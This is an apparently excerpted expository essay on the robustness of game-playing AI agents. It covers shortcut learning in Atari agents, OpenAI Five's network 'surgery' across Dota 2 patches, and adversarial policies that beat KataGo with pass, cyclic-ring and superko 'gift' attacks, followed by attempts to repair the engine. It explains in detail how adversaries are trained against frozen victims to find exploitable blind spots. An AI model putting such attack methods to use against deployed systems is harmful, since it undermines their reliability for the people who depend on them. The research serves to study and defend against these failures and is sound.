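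Three games are too few to establish how strong either side is at this handicap. If each game is an independent trial, a 2–1 result is compatible with Shin having anything from a 9% to a 99% chance of winning each one. The match also included no even games and no games in which KataGo had more time, so nobody can say how much of the result was due to the stones and how much to the clock.

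## Video-game agents after rule changes and patches

Leela and KataGo look ahead with a simulator, so updating the simulator can correct some of what an old network gets wrong. Many video-game agents don't look ahead this way. A typical Atari agent's network picks a joystick movement directly from the last few screen images, without any search. If a programmer changes the game's rules, the agent receives no separate information about the change, and its weights still contain what it learned under the old rules.

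### Early tests with Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained an agent on the ordinary game with A3C, a standard method of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). They then tested the agent, without further training, on versions with the paddle raised by a few pixels or a wall in the middle of the screen.

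With the raised paddle, the agent averaged 0.6 points per game when it was given only the image, and 11.1 when it was also given labels for the objects. The researchers' program learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick, and used them to plan its moves. It scored 41.4 with the raised paddle and 36.3 in ordinary Breakout.

We can't tell from these results how much the A3C agent's score dropped, because the researchers give no score for it in the ordinary game. The agent had also trained on only 200,000 frames, while Atari experiments now commonly use 40 million. A wall in the middle of the screen makes Breakout harder for people too, so a lower score there doesn't necessarily mean the agent learned the wrong thing.

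### Atari games made easier

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this last problem by focusing on changes that make a game easier. They tested agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games and compared them with 128 people. The agents had trained only on the original games.

The altered games came from HackAtari, a test suite introduced in a 2024 paper of the same name. It changes values in the console's memory while the game is running. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works best for switching things off. In the platform game Kangaroo, for example, HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders, because the memory doesn't store their positions.

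Delfosse and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply in many of the simplified games, across several training methods and network designs, even though an agent that had learned what matters in a game should do at least as well when an obstacle disappears. In a summary, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) mention agents that fail to cross a road with no moving cars. The drops varied a good deal between agents, and Pong shows how a drop can happen and how an agent can avoid it.

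### What the Pong agents were watching

In Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball, and the first to score 21 points wins. The opponent in the Atari version is a simple program whose paddle follows the ball. An agent can therefore locate the ball by looking at either the ball itself or the opponent's paddle. Both methods win points in training, so the reward does little to favor looking at the ball.

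*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that a Pong agent designed to make its decisions readable seemed to base its movements on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable guide than the ball, which flickers on an Atari screen. When the researchers made that paddle invisible but let it keep playing, the scores of this agent and of ordinary deep-learning agents collapsed.

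The network was never trained on screens with a missing paddle, which could be enough to explain the collapse. The "lazy enemy" version that Delfosse and colleagues used is a better test, because both paddles and the ball stay visible. In this version, the opponent returns the ball and then stays still until the ball comes back.

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 100, and the ball will reach the agent's side at a height of 40. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball down towards 40, so an agent that copies the paddle also ends up near 40 and returns the ball. The lazy opponent stays at 100, so the same agent stays near 100 and misses, even though this opponent is easier to beat.

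Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, because the agent relies on something that accompanies success in training but isn't part of the task. Ordinary testing can easily miss it. Delfosse and colleagues report that the agent had a perfect score in the original game, and that maps of the parts of the screen that influenced its decisions looked sensible.

IMPALA, a DeepMind design that learns from many copies of a game at once, didn't depend on this shortcut and lost hardly any of its score against the lazy opponent. It's not clear which feature of its network or training made the difference, but the result shows that an agent can learn Pong from rewards without failing in this way.

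### Comparing the agents with people

The people in the study didn't suffer the same kind of drop when the games became easier. But they were novices, and in Pong they lost to both the ordinary opponent and the lazy one. The comparison therefore shows how well each player copes with a change, not who is better at the game.

The distinction matters because a common way to measure robustness is to calculate the share of performance that a player keeps. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

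retained performance = (score in the changed game − lowest possible score) / (score in the original − lowest possible score)

Pong scores run from −21 to 21. By this measure, an agent that falls from 21 to 0 keeps 21/42, or 50%, of its performance. A beginner who goes from −15 to −14 keeps 7/6, or 117%, although the beginner still loses heavily and the agent breaks even. (These scores are made up for illustration.)

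People also had the advantage of already knowing how balls and obstacles behave, and they could change their approach as soon as they noticed something odd, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. The comparison is still fair, since adapting on the spot is the ability in question. But the human results don't show that people had learned the original games better than the agents had. People may have learned less about each game and relied more on what they knew before.

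### More kinds of change

JAXtari, a newer test suite, avoids the limits of HackAtari by rebuilding the games from scratch. It includes more than 45 games, and researchers can move the ladders in Kangaroo, replace the graphics, alter the physics or turn a bonus into a penalty. Delfosse and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour, to train agents on the ordinary versions of 15 games. They then tested the agents on altered versions. The agents usually did worse after a change and rarely did better.

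Some of these drops are better evidence of shortcuts than others. If a bonus becomes a penalty but looks the same, an agent with fixed weights will keep collecting it, just as the Hex network kept building chains in Misère Hex. A person would also have to lose some points before noticing the change. In the lazy-enemy version of Pong, everything the agent needs is on the screen and its original goal still applies, so a drop there is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

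The rebuilt games also make retraining much quicker. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, a PPO agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour from screen images, or in under 17 minutes from a list of objects. For a game of this size, retraining on the altered version is often the simplest solution, provided someone knows the game has changed.

### Agents that see objects

Giving the agent a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, one proposed remedy, doesn't prevent shortcuts by itself. The agent that showed the problem in Pong already worked with objects, and A3C still did badly in the altered versions of Breakout even with the labels that Kansky and colleagues added to its input.

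The way an agent receives the positions may matter more. In Asterix, the player collects cauldrons and other items from several platforms. A cauldron five pixels to the right calls for the same response on every platform, but its screen coordinates are different each time, so an agent that receives those coordinates has to learn the response again and again. Derstroff and colleagues instead subtract the player's position from the position of every object:

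relative position = object's position − player's position

If the whole scene shifts, the shift appears in both terms and cancels out, so the agent receives the same input and chooses the same action.

Researchers trained otherwise identical transformer networks on 13 Atari games, using either screen coordinates or relative coordinates, for 40 million frames per game (about 185 hours of play at 60 frames a second). The networks then played altered games from HackAtari without further training. Performance fell by 30% with screen coordinates and by 4% with relative coordinates.

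Relative coordinates also improved play in the original games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, the average over the middle half of the results rose from 0.54 to 1.10. An agent that learned from images scored 0.69. With a simpler type of network, relative coordinates raised the score only from 0.62 to 0.77, so the size of the benefit depends on the network design.

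This is the best evidence so far that an Atari agent can keep most of its skill through changes it hasn't trained on, but the method needs a good deal of human help. The researchers extract the objects from the game's memory and choose which one to measure from, usually the player. The method also deals mainly with things that have moved, and there's no obvious reason it would fix the Pong shortcut. The earlier Pong agent relied on the height of the opponent's paddle relative to its own, and relative coordinates supply that number directly.

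Overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt produced nearly all of this recent work and also built both test suites. The basic finding, that small changes can badly hurt a trained agent's performance, agrees with the older Breakout results from a different group. Independent replication would be more useful for the comparison with people and the 4% figure.

### OpenAI Five and the changing rules of Dota 2

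The Atari agents received no further training after each change. OpenAI Five's developers could keep training it when the game changed, but starting again each time was impractical. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI built this agent, which beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. A game takes about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers describing the situation and chose an action 7.5 times a second, without search. It learned by self-play and played a limited version of the game, with 17 of the 117 characters (called heroes) and without a few items.

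Valve regularly releases new versions of Dota 2 that change items, abilities and the map. OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019, and three major versions of the game came into use during that time. OpenAI Five's developers also kept adding inputs and actions, and they greatly enlarged the network. Altogether they made more than twenty major changes, using techniques they called "surgery" to carry over the old weights.

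### How surgery works

The aim of surgery is to produce a network of a different shape that initially behaves exactly like the old one. The easiest case is a new input. Suppose a unit in the network calculates

0.5 × health + 0.2 × gold

and the developers want to add the time until certain computer-controlled creatures appear. They give the new input a weight of zero:

0.5 × health + 0.2 × gold + 0 × time

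The weight on the time input starts at zero, so the agent's output is unchanged in every situation and it plays as well as before. If the time is useful, training will move the weight away from zero. Soemers and colleagues used the same method for input grids that had no counterpart in the old board game.

Adding units inside the network takes one more step. Take two successive layers, where the first turns an input x into y and the second turns y into z:

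y = W₁x + b₁

z = W₂y + b₂

The new units in the first layer get random incoming weights, so they produce some additional numbers u. The second layer gives all of these numbers a weight of zero:

new z = W₂y + 0 × u + b₂ = z

The rest of the network receives the same values as before. The random weights make the new units different from one another. If the units started out identical, training would adjust them in the same way and they would remain identical.

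This doesn't work for every part of the network. Most of OpenAI Five's weights were in a recurrent layer, which serves as a memory by feeding its output back into itself at the next step. When the developers doubled this layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, they couldn't keep the new units separate from the old ones. Random weights of the usual size would have disturbed the old units, while weights of zero would have left the new units identical to one another. They used smaller random weights, as large as possible without noticeably reducing the agent's skill.

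Removing an input is also difficult because the old network may depend on it, so the developers often left obsolete inputs in place and set them to a constant value. After each operation, they ran the system for several hours without changing any weights, so that the training procedure could adjust to the new network and collect new games.

### When the rules themselves change

Even when surgery preserves the network's behaviour, that behaviour may work less well under new rules. For some changes, including new versions of Dota 2, Berner and colleagues could switch all the training games to the new rules at once, because the old agent still played well enough to adapt smoothly. Where possible, though, they introduced a change gradually, raising the share of training games that used it from none to all. If the agent's skill fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

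The developers learned the value of gradual changes from buyback, an action that lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back immediately. A hand-written script had controlled buyback, and when the developers handed control to the network all at once, it used buyback badly. Because both sides in self-play made the same mistakes, the agent adapted the rest of its strategy to games full of poor buybacks, and its overall skill dropped significantly. Introducing the action gradually gave the agent time to learn it without unlearning other things.

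OpenAI Five moved to version 7.21d of Dota 2 only eight days before it beat OG, which was too little time to train a new agent. But the match doesn't show how the agent would have played without those eight days of training. New versions may have hurt the agents' play. The researchers rated all the earlier agents in the final version of the game, and they believe this made those agents look weaker than they had been in their own versions.

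A few days after the match, OpenAI let the public play against the agent, partly to see whether unusual tactics could beat it. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games. Humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but excluding those, it still won 99%. The games used the rules in force at the time, so they tested how the agent handled unfamiliar opponents but not how it handled rule changes.

OpenAI Five's training was more varied than the Atari agents'. The heroes and the items they bought changed at random from game to game, and a fifth of its games were against older versions of itself. A Pong agent always plays the same program, so a habit of following the opponent's paddle can work in every game. Such a habit is less likely to work when the opponents keep changing. The varied training may have made OpenAI Five easier to adapt, although OpenAI didn't compare it with an agent whose training was less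 varied.

### Rerun

After the match, the developers trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights to find out how much surgery had saved. Rerun used the final version of the game, the final inputs and the full-sized network from the beginning. The table gives computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to running 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The figures include the computing used to update the weights but not the computing used to play the games.

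| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computing | 770 by the match with OG | 150 |
| Rules | Several versions of Dota 2 | Final version only |
| Recurrent layer | 2,048 units, later 4,096 | 4,096 units throughout |
| Training settings | Many experimental changes | Four settings changed, mostly to a plan |
| Wins when the two played each other | Under 2% | Over 98% |

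Rerun's 98% win rate against OpenAI Five corresponds to a lead of about 680 Elo, and Rerun was still improving when the developers stopped training it. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower standard after about five times as much computing. At first glance, this looks like negative transfer on a very large scale.

The old weights may not fully explain OpenAI Five's lower plateau. Rerun also benefited from what the team had learned about training during ten months of experiments on OpenAI Five. Isolating the effect of the weights would require giving both agents the same settings and the same amount of further training. There was also only one run of each kind. Berner and colleagues nevertheless regard the lower plateau as a weakness of surgery, and they leave the problem of continuing a long training run without harming its final performance to future work.

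Surgery still made sense while the game and the agent were changing. Restarting after each of twenty major changes, with every run as long as Rerun, would have taken 40 months and about 3,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly four times what OpenAI Five used. The developers call this estimate naive, because they would have made fewer changes if each one had taken two months. They also could not have begun with Rerun, since its design came out of the first project. Once the rules and the design were settled, however, training from scratch used less compute than the original run and produced a much stronger agent.

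## Attacks on Go engines under unchanged rules

Members of the public who looked for tactics to beat OpenAI Five had only their own experience to guide them. A program can search much more thoroughly by playing a million games against the same opponent. Wang and colleagues took this approach with KataGo. Their program played by the normal rules of Go and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although a beginner can beat the program.

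These attacks are relevant to changed games because they also cause distribution shift. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) points out that self-play exposes an engine to only a particular range of play. An opponent can take the game outside that range with legal moves, either on purpose or by playing badly.

### Training against a frozen opponent

An adversarial policy, or adversary, is a player trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. Wang and colleagues kept the victim's weights fixed and trained only the adversary, whereas in self-play both players improve together. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its outputs, but they didn't use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this much access.

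The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The search also had to change. An ordinary engine uses its own network to predict both players' moves, which would be a mistake against a very different opponent. When it is KataGo's turn in the adversary's search tree, the search picks a reply at random according to KataGo's own policy output. Suppose that a trap wins if KataGo makes a natural reply and loses if it makes the one correct reply, and that KataGo's policy output gives the natural reply 90%. An ordinary search would end up valuing the trap at close to −1, as it does at queen odds. The adversary's search sends about nine visits in ten to the natural reply, so the trap is worth

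0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Joshi's search-contempt also models a fallible opponent, but it gets the opponent's likely replies from a short search with the engine's own network.

This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. The researchers also tried a more accurate model that runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move could take about 2.5 million evaluations of KataGo's network, so they used the simpler model for training and most matches.

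An untrained network loses almost every game to a strong engine, so it learns little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversaries against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. This was possible because KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training. In the second of their two attacks, the adversary first faced a very early KataGo network without search, then ten later ones. After that it faced the strongest of these with more and more search, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072. It advanced to the next stage when it won more than half its games, or more than 75% in the later stages.

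### The pass attack

The first adversary gets KataGo to end the game too early. It secures one corner and lets KataGo take most of the rest of the board, where the adversary leaves a few stray stones that a human would call dead. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

KataGo has lost under Tromp–Taylor scoring because the uncaptured stray stones keep most of its empty area from counting, while the adversary's corner counts in full. The researchers used slightly modified rules that automatically remove some dead stones, but only where KataGo's surrounding group would survive even if KataGo passed on every turn. KataGo had stopped playing before its groups were that secure, so the stray stones stayed on the board.

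The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took about 20 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo's network. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by about 86.

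A small amount of search stopped the attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo had 8 visits per move. When the adversary used a more accurate model of KataGo, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but 8% at 16. From 32 visits, neither version of the adversary could exploit KataGo. This makes sense because the mistake is only two moves deep, so once the search tries both passes, the simulator scores the game as a loss.

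The network alone can be fragile at the end of a game. An earlier KataGo network playing without search lost every game to a program that made random legal moves. It became much harder to exploit when it used search with at least four visits per move.

### The dispute over scoring

Some people objected that KataGo had not really lost, because human players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would then win easily. On this view, KataGo passed because it had learned, or was configured, to play like a human, and the researchers then scored the game by a rule that people don't use.

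Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules they had set for the match, which it had been trained on. They had turned off its optional features for human play, including one that encourages it to pass when the game is nearly over. All of KataGo's rule sets score the board automatically, so it never learned from games in which two people settled the result by agreement. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimated that a few per cent of its training games used the match rules, or perhaps 10% to 20% including rule sets with irrelevant differences. No other rule set was more common.

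The reply shows that the test was fair to KataGo. But the attack fails when KataGo searches with 32 visits and wouldn't work under human scoring, so it matters little to people who play against KataGo or study with it. It reveals more about how the network handles rules. The network received the rules as input and had trained under them, yet it predicted a large win in positions that those rules scored as a loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions were too different from those in its self-play games. A network can evidently learn to evaluate them correctly, because the adversary's own network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%.

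To block the attack, the researchers allowed KataGo to pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely secure territory. The adversary then lost every game. The patched program was about as strong as the original in normal play, but it could no longer pass in a seki, where whoever moves first loses stones and the right move is often to pass. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to move in the seki and loses by 25.5.

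### The cyclic attack, move by move

The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Because the ring has enemy stones inside it as well, KataGo can save it only by making two secure holes, capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting it to a safe group. It often fails to do any of these in time.

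A Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

- By move 9, the adversary has played several poor moves, and KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%.
- At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, and KataGo's stones grow around it. Elsewhere the adversary plays near the edge and lets KataGo dominate the centre.
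- At move 74, the adversary begins to use these "dead" stones to help surround the ring. This takes more than 100 moves, many of which KataGo doesn't answer directly.
- Until move 189, KataGo could still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that someone who had played Go for a few months might find a saving move. KataGo doesn't play one, and move 189 makes the capture unavoidable.

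The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo can't recover. The margins are usually large because the adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page by the research organisation FAR AI, lists sample games against KataGo with ten million visits per move. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

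The attack needs a large board. The adversary built rings and won games on boards of 12 × 12 or larger, but did neither on smaller ones.

### Win rates and the effect of search

The table gives the adversary's results on the full board. It used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
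| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The original version did no better than the patched one, so the attack doesn't depend on the patch. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games at that level, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. To save time, KataGo also ran 1,024 parallel search threads in those games, which tends to make it somewhat weaker at a given number of visits, but it was still far stronger than any human in normal play.

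Training this adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo's network, mostly because the opponents it faced later in training ran long searches. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

Search helped KataGo, but the adversary partly adapted to it. Pelrine found the last position KataGo could still have won in each of ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. It had lost these games to an earlier adversary, trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. The researchers repeated the test with five games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary at one million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five positions.

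The final adversary seems to have learned to set traps that take more moves to complete. The ring was captured an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win in games against the less thorough search, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo searched with ten million visits. The network rates the ring as safe, and as with the delayed stalemate, the simulator can correct it only once the search reaches the capture.

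The adversary doesn't win by calculating better than KataGo. Giving it more than 600 visits didn't help and may have hurt. Pelrine looked at ten of its defeats and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but didn't, sometimes because its search mispredicted KataGo's moves by modelling it as a player that doesn't look ahead. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but often with moves it might have made anyway to finish a game it was winning. A win for KataGo therefore doesn't show that it detected the threat.

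### People using the attack, and other engines

Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. On the online Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

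Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine stones would almost always win against any opponent, human or computer. Even Shin Jin-seo lost one of his three two-stone games against a later version of KataGo. The comparison is loose because the networks and playing conditions differed, but it shows that Pelrine's results have little to do with ordinary strength at Go.

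The adversary itself did much worse against other engines. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both of which used enough search to be superhuman. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted these opponents' moves. Even these win rates are high for a player of its standard, since the best humans almost never beat such programs.

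Pelrine's games suggest that the adversary's low score against Leela Zero is mainly due to those poor predictions. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits per move, and also beat it at 100,000. Other people have since used the attack against the engines ELF OpenGo, SAI and FineArt. Several engines therefore share the weakness, and a person who understands the attack can adapt it to an opponent better than the adversary can.

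The attack also works badly against some much weaker versions of KataGo. The final adversary won every game against the strongest network when that network played without search, but did poorly against the very early network it had first trained against. Pelrine's analysis of the games suggests that the early network was no better at detecting the danger. It made more unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save its large group. The strong network may therefore be vulnerable partly because it doesn't use moves to defend groups it evaluates as safe.

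### A circle of winners

Tony Wang, a novice at Go, played two games against each adversary to check whether they were good at Go in general. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by more than 250 points each time. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, KGS ranked it at around 17 kyu, a novice rank.

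The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best human players, and an amateur beats the adversary. Game theorists call such a relationship non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The amateur's win also distinguishes the attack from ordinary progress, because a better Go engine would have beaten amateurs too.

Elo ratings can't represent this circle, because they give each player a single number. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo, so a rating based only on the adversary's games against KataGo at 4,096 visits would place it hundreds of points above an engine far stronger than any human, even though its KGS rank is that of a beginner.

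The adversary was at a disadvantage against people because its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much, since the attack transferred poorly even between some versions of KataGo. They didn't test this with a model trained on human games.

The result was a surprise partly because idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training falls short of that ideal, and in games like rock-paper-scissors, self-play can go in cycles, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an earlier one. Earlier research had argued that such cycles become less common in games like Go as players improve. But a superhuman engine can still be part of one, since KataGo beats people, people beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

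### Evidence from inside KataGo

In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until very late. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the ring is captured. Sometimes it swings back and forth first, as in one game during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

These predictions show that KataGo misjudges the position, but not that the ring is the cause. To test whether it was, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring complete in one position and broken in the other. They chose changes that left the winner, the best move and the fate of every group the same. In two of the pairs, many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. The board's unfamiliarity can't fully explain this, because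 both positions in a pair look almost equally unfamiliar.

The researchers also compared the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to the network's outputs. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each an internal grid the size of the board. Two or three of them differed across the entire board between the complete and broken rings. These channels showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken and the change made no difference to it. They also stood out when the researchers compared the original network with one that KataGo's developers had later trained on ring positions.

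This links the channels to the error but doesn't show that they cause it. The researchers examined only a few positions and didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. The two networks also began to differ clearly several layers before layer 26, so the mistake may start earlier.

Wu has suggested that the mistake might come from how the network counts liberties. A network of small filters has to pass information about a group from stone to stone, and in a ring that information can travel back to where it started. If the network doesn't keep track of which liberties it has already counted, it may count the same one several times and rate the ring as very safe. For example, it might count twelve liberties for a ring that has six. The experiments with broken rings fit this hypothesis but don't test it directly.

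KataGo's inputs include some liberty counts computed by ordinary program code. Wu added them because Go networks sometimes fail to detect that they can capture or lose a large group on the next move. These counts don't prevent the cyclic attack. One likely reason is that a ring can be doomed while it still has several liberties.

### An earlier measure of the same problem

Timbers and colleagues had independently developed a similar method and applied it to several games. A best response is the strategy that does best against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, and finding it is a single-player problem. A strategy's exploitability is how much better the best response does against it than perfect play would guarantee.

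With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, and both players taking each colour equally often, perfect play on both sides averages 0 by symmetry. An opponent who wins a fraction w of its games then shows that

exploitability ≥ w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

The result is only a minimum because a better opponent may exist. Exploitability is 0 for a perfect player and 1 for a player that a best response always beats.

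*Approximate Exploitability* approximates the best response to a victim by training an opponent that combines a neural network with a tree search that consults the victim's policy. One victim was a private replica of AlphaZero playing Go. According to Wang and colleagues, the trained opponent won 90% of its games against the replica without search and 65% against the replica using 800 visits per move. If the opponent played each colour equally often, the replica's exploitability at 800 visits was at least 0.30. The corresponding figure for KataGo at 4,096 visits is about 0.95.

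The attackers differed in method and amount of training, so these numbers don't show that KataGo is easier to exploit than AlphaZero. The strength of the AlphaZero replica is also uncertain, because it never played KataGo or a person. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from about the level of the world's top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. KataGo at ten million visits is far stronger than that, so the cyclic attack is much stronger evidence that superhuman play doesn't prevent this kind of failure. The AlphaZero result still adds support, because a separate team found that another engine trained by self-play was exploitable.

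### Did KataGo learn the rule of capture?

The rule of capture is the same for groups of every shape. KataGo's simulator applies it correctly, but its network has to estimate long in advance whether a group will survive. The network can make these estimates well in ordinary games even if its method fails for some shapes. Large rings are very rare in normal play, so self-play did little to correct a method that miscounts them. The Pong agent relied on a similar shortcut when it followed its opponent's paddle.

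The evidence that KataGo uses such a substitute is fairly strong, because breaking the ring changed its evaluation even when this didn't affect whether the group lived. Rings may not be the only shape it fails on. Partway through training, the adversary won by capturing large groups with few liberties, most of which weren't rings. That attack worked against the network alone but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

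KataGo misjudged rings under the rules on which it had trained, whereas the Hex network's preference for long chains was correct until the rules changed to Misère Hex. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited KataGo's weakness, although people had used the program since 2019. A rule change could accidentally expose such a hidden error if it made a rare shape common. However, the adversary played about a million games in search of a weakness, while the inventor of a new variant isn't usually trying to defeat the engine, so the 97.3% win rate is a poor guide to how KataGo would do in a typical altered game.

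Wang and colleagues also built by hand a strange starting position that KataGo can misplay even without an adversary. Black has several separate columns of stones. If White plays between two of them, Black should immediately connect those two. If White plays elsewhere, Black can connect any two. Once Black has joined all the columns, it captures a large white group and wins. As in Riis's version of Nim, the player can often find the right move just by looking at what the opponent has done. Yet when KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that the strategy is hard for KataGo because it has to be followed without a single mistake over many moves.

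## Attempts to repair the Go engines

KataGo's developers began to repair the cyclic weakness in December 2022 by adding ring-shaped groups to its training. Training can include only some of the possible rings, so the repair depends on how well the network generalises to the rest. People find this easy, and an amateur who knows the trap can escape almost any version of it by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

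In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (AAAI 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested KataGo's repair and two others by training new attackers against frozen copies of each repaired engine, as Wang and colleagues had done with the original. All three engines failed one of the paper's standards, "human robustness", which an engine fails if it loses a game that a person of ordinary skill could reliably have won by taking over from the attacker at the right moment.

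### Training on ring positions

KataGo's developers repaired it by changing a very small part of its training. At first, they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. They added other kinds of ring as Go players online found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to FAR AI. The unrepaired network had lost every game under those conditions.

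Wang and colleagues then continued training their attacker against the repaired network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with a network from December 2023, which had received about 3.3 times as much training since the repair began. Their attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. This attacker made nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original attacker's shapes had varied. The extra training had probably made many forms of the trap ineffective.

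In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to the training data. By May, the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They estimate that this network is superhuman at only 64 visits. The new attacker also won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained for that network. The large ring was therefore a weakness before Wu's latest additions, which didn't remove it.

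### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues looked for attacks that don't use rings by starting with an early version of the original attacker, from before it had learned to use rings. They trained this version against the December 2023 network, and the attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new tactic that depends on the superko rule.

Suppose that KataGo is White and has a single stone between two empty points, with no other liberties.

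1. White fills one of the empty points, which makes a pair of stones with one liberty. This is the "gift".
2. Black fills the other point and captures both stones.
3. White now wants to play on the middle point again and capture the stone that Black has just placed. But this would leave the board exactly as it was before step 1.

The basic ko rule allows the recapture, because the white pair was still on the board just before Black's last move. Positional superko forbids it, because only the arrangement of stones matters under that rule. Under situational superko, whose turn it is also matters. White was to move before step 1 and Black would be to move after step 3, so the recapture is legal. The attacker arranges the surrounding stones so that, when White can't recapture, a black group that seemed dead survives.

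KataGo trained under superko, and its inputs mark the moves that superko forbids. Yet its predictions in these positions don't change when the superko setting changes, probably because the choice of superko rule almost never affects the best move and the same shape is usually harmless. KataGo's gift wouldn't have helped White under any rules, even without superko. In the pass attack, too, KataGo received the relevant rule as an input but failed to apply it in unusual positions.

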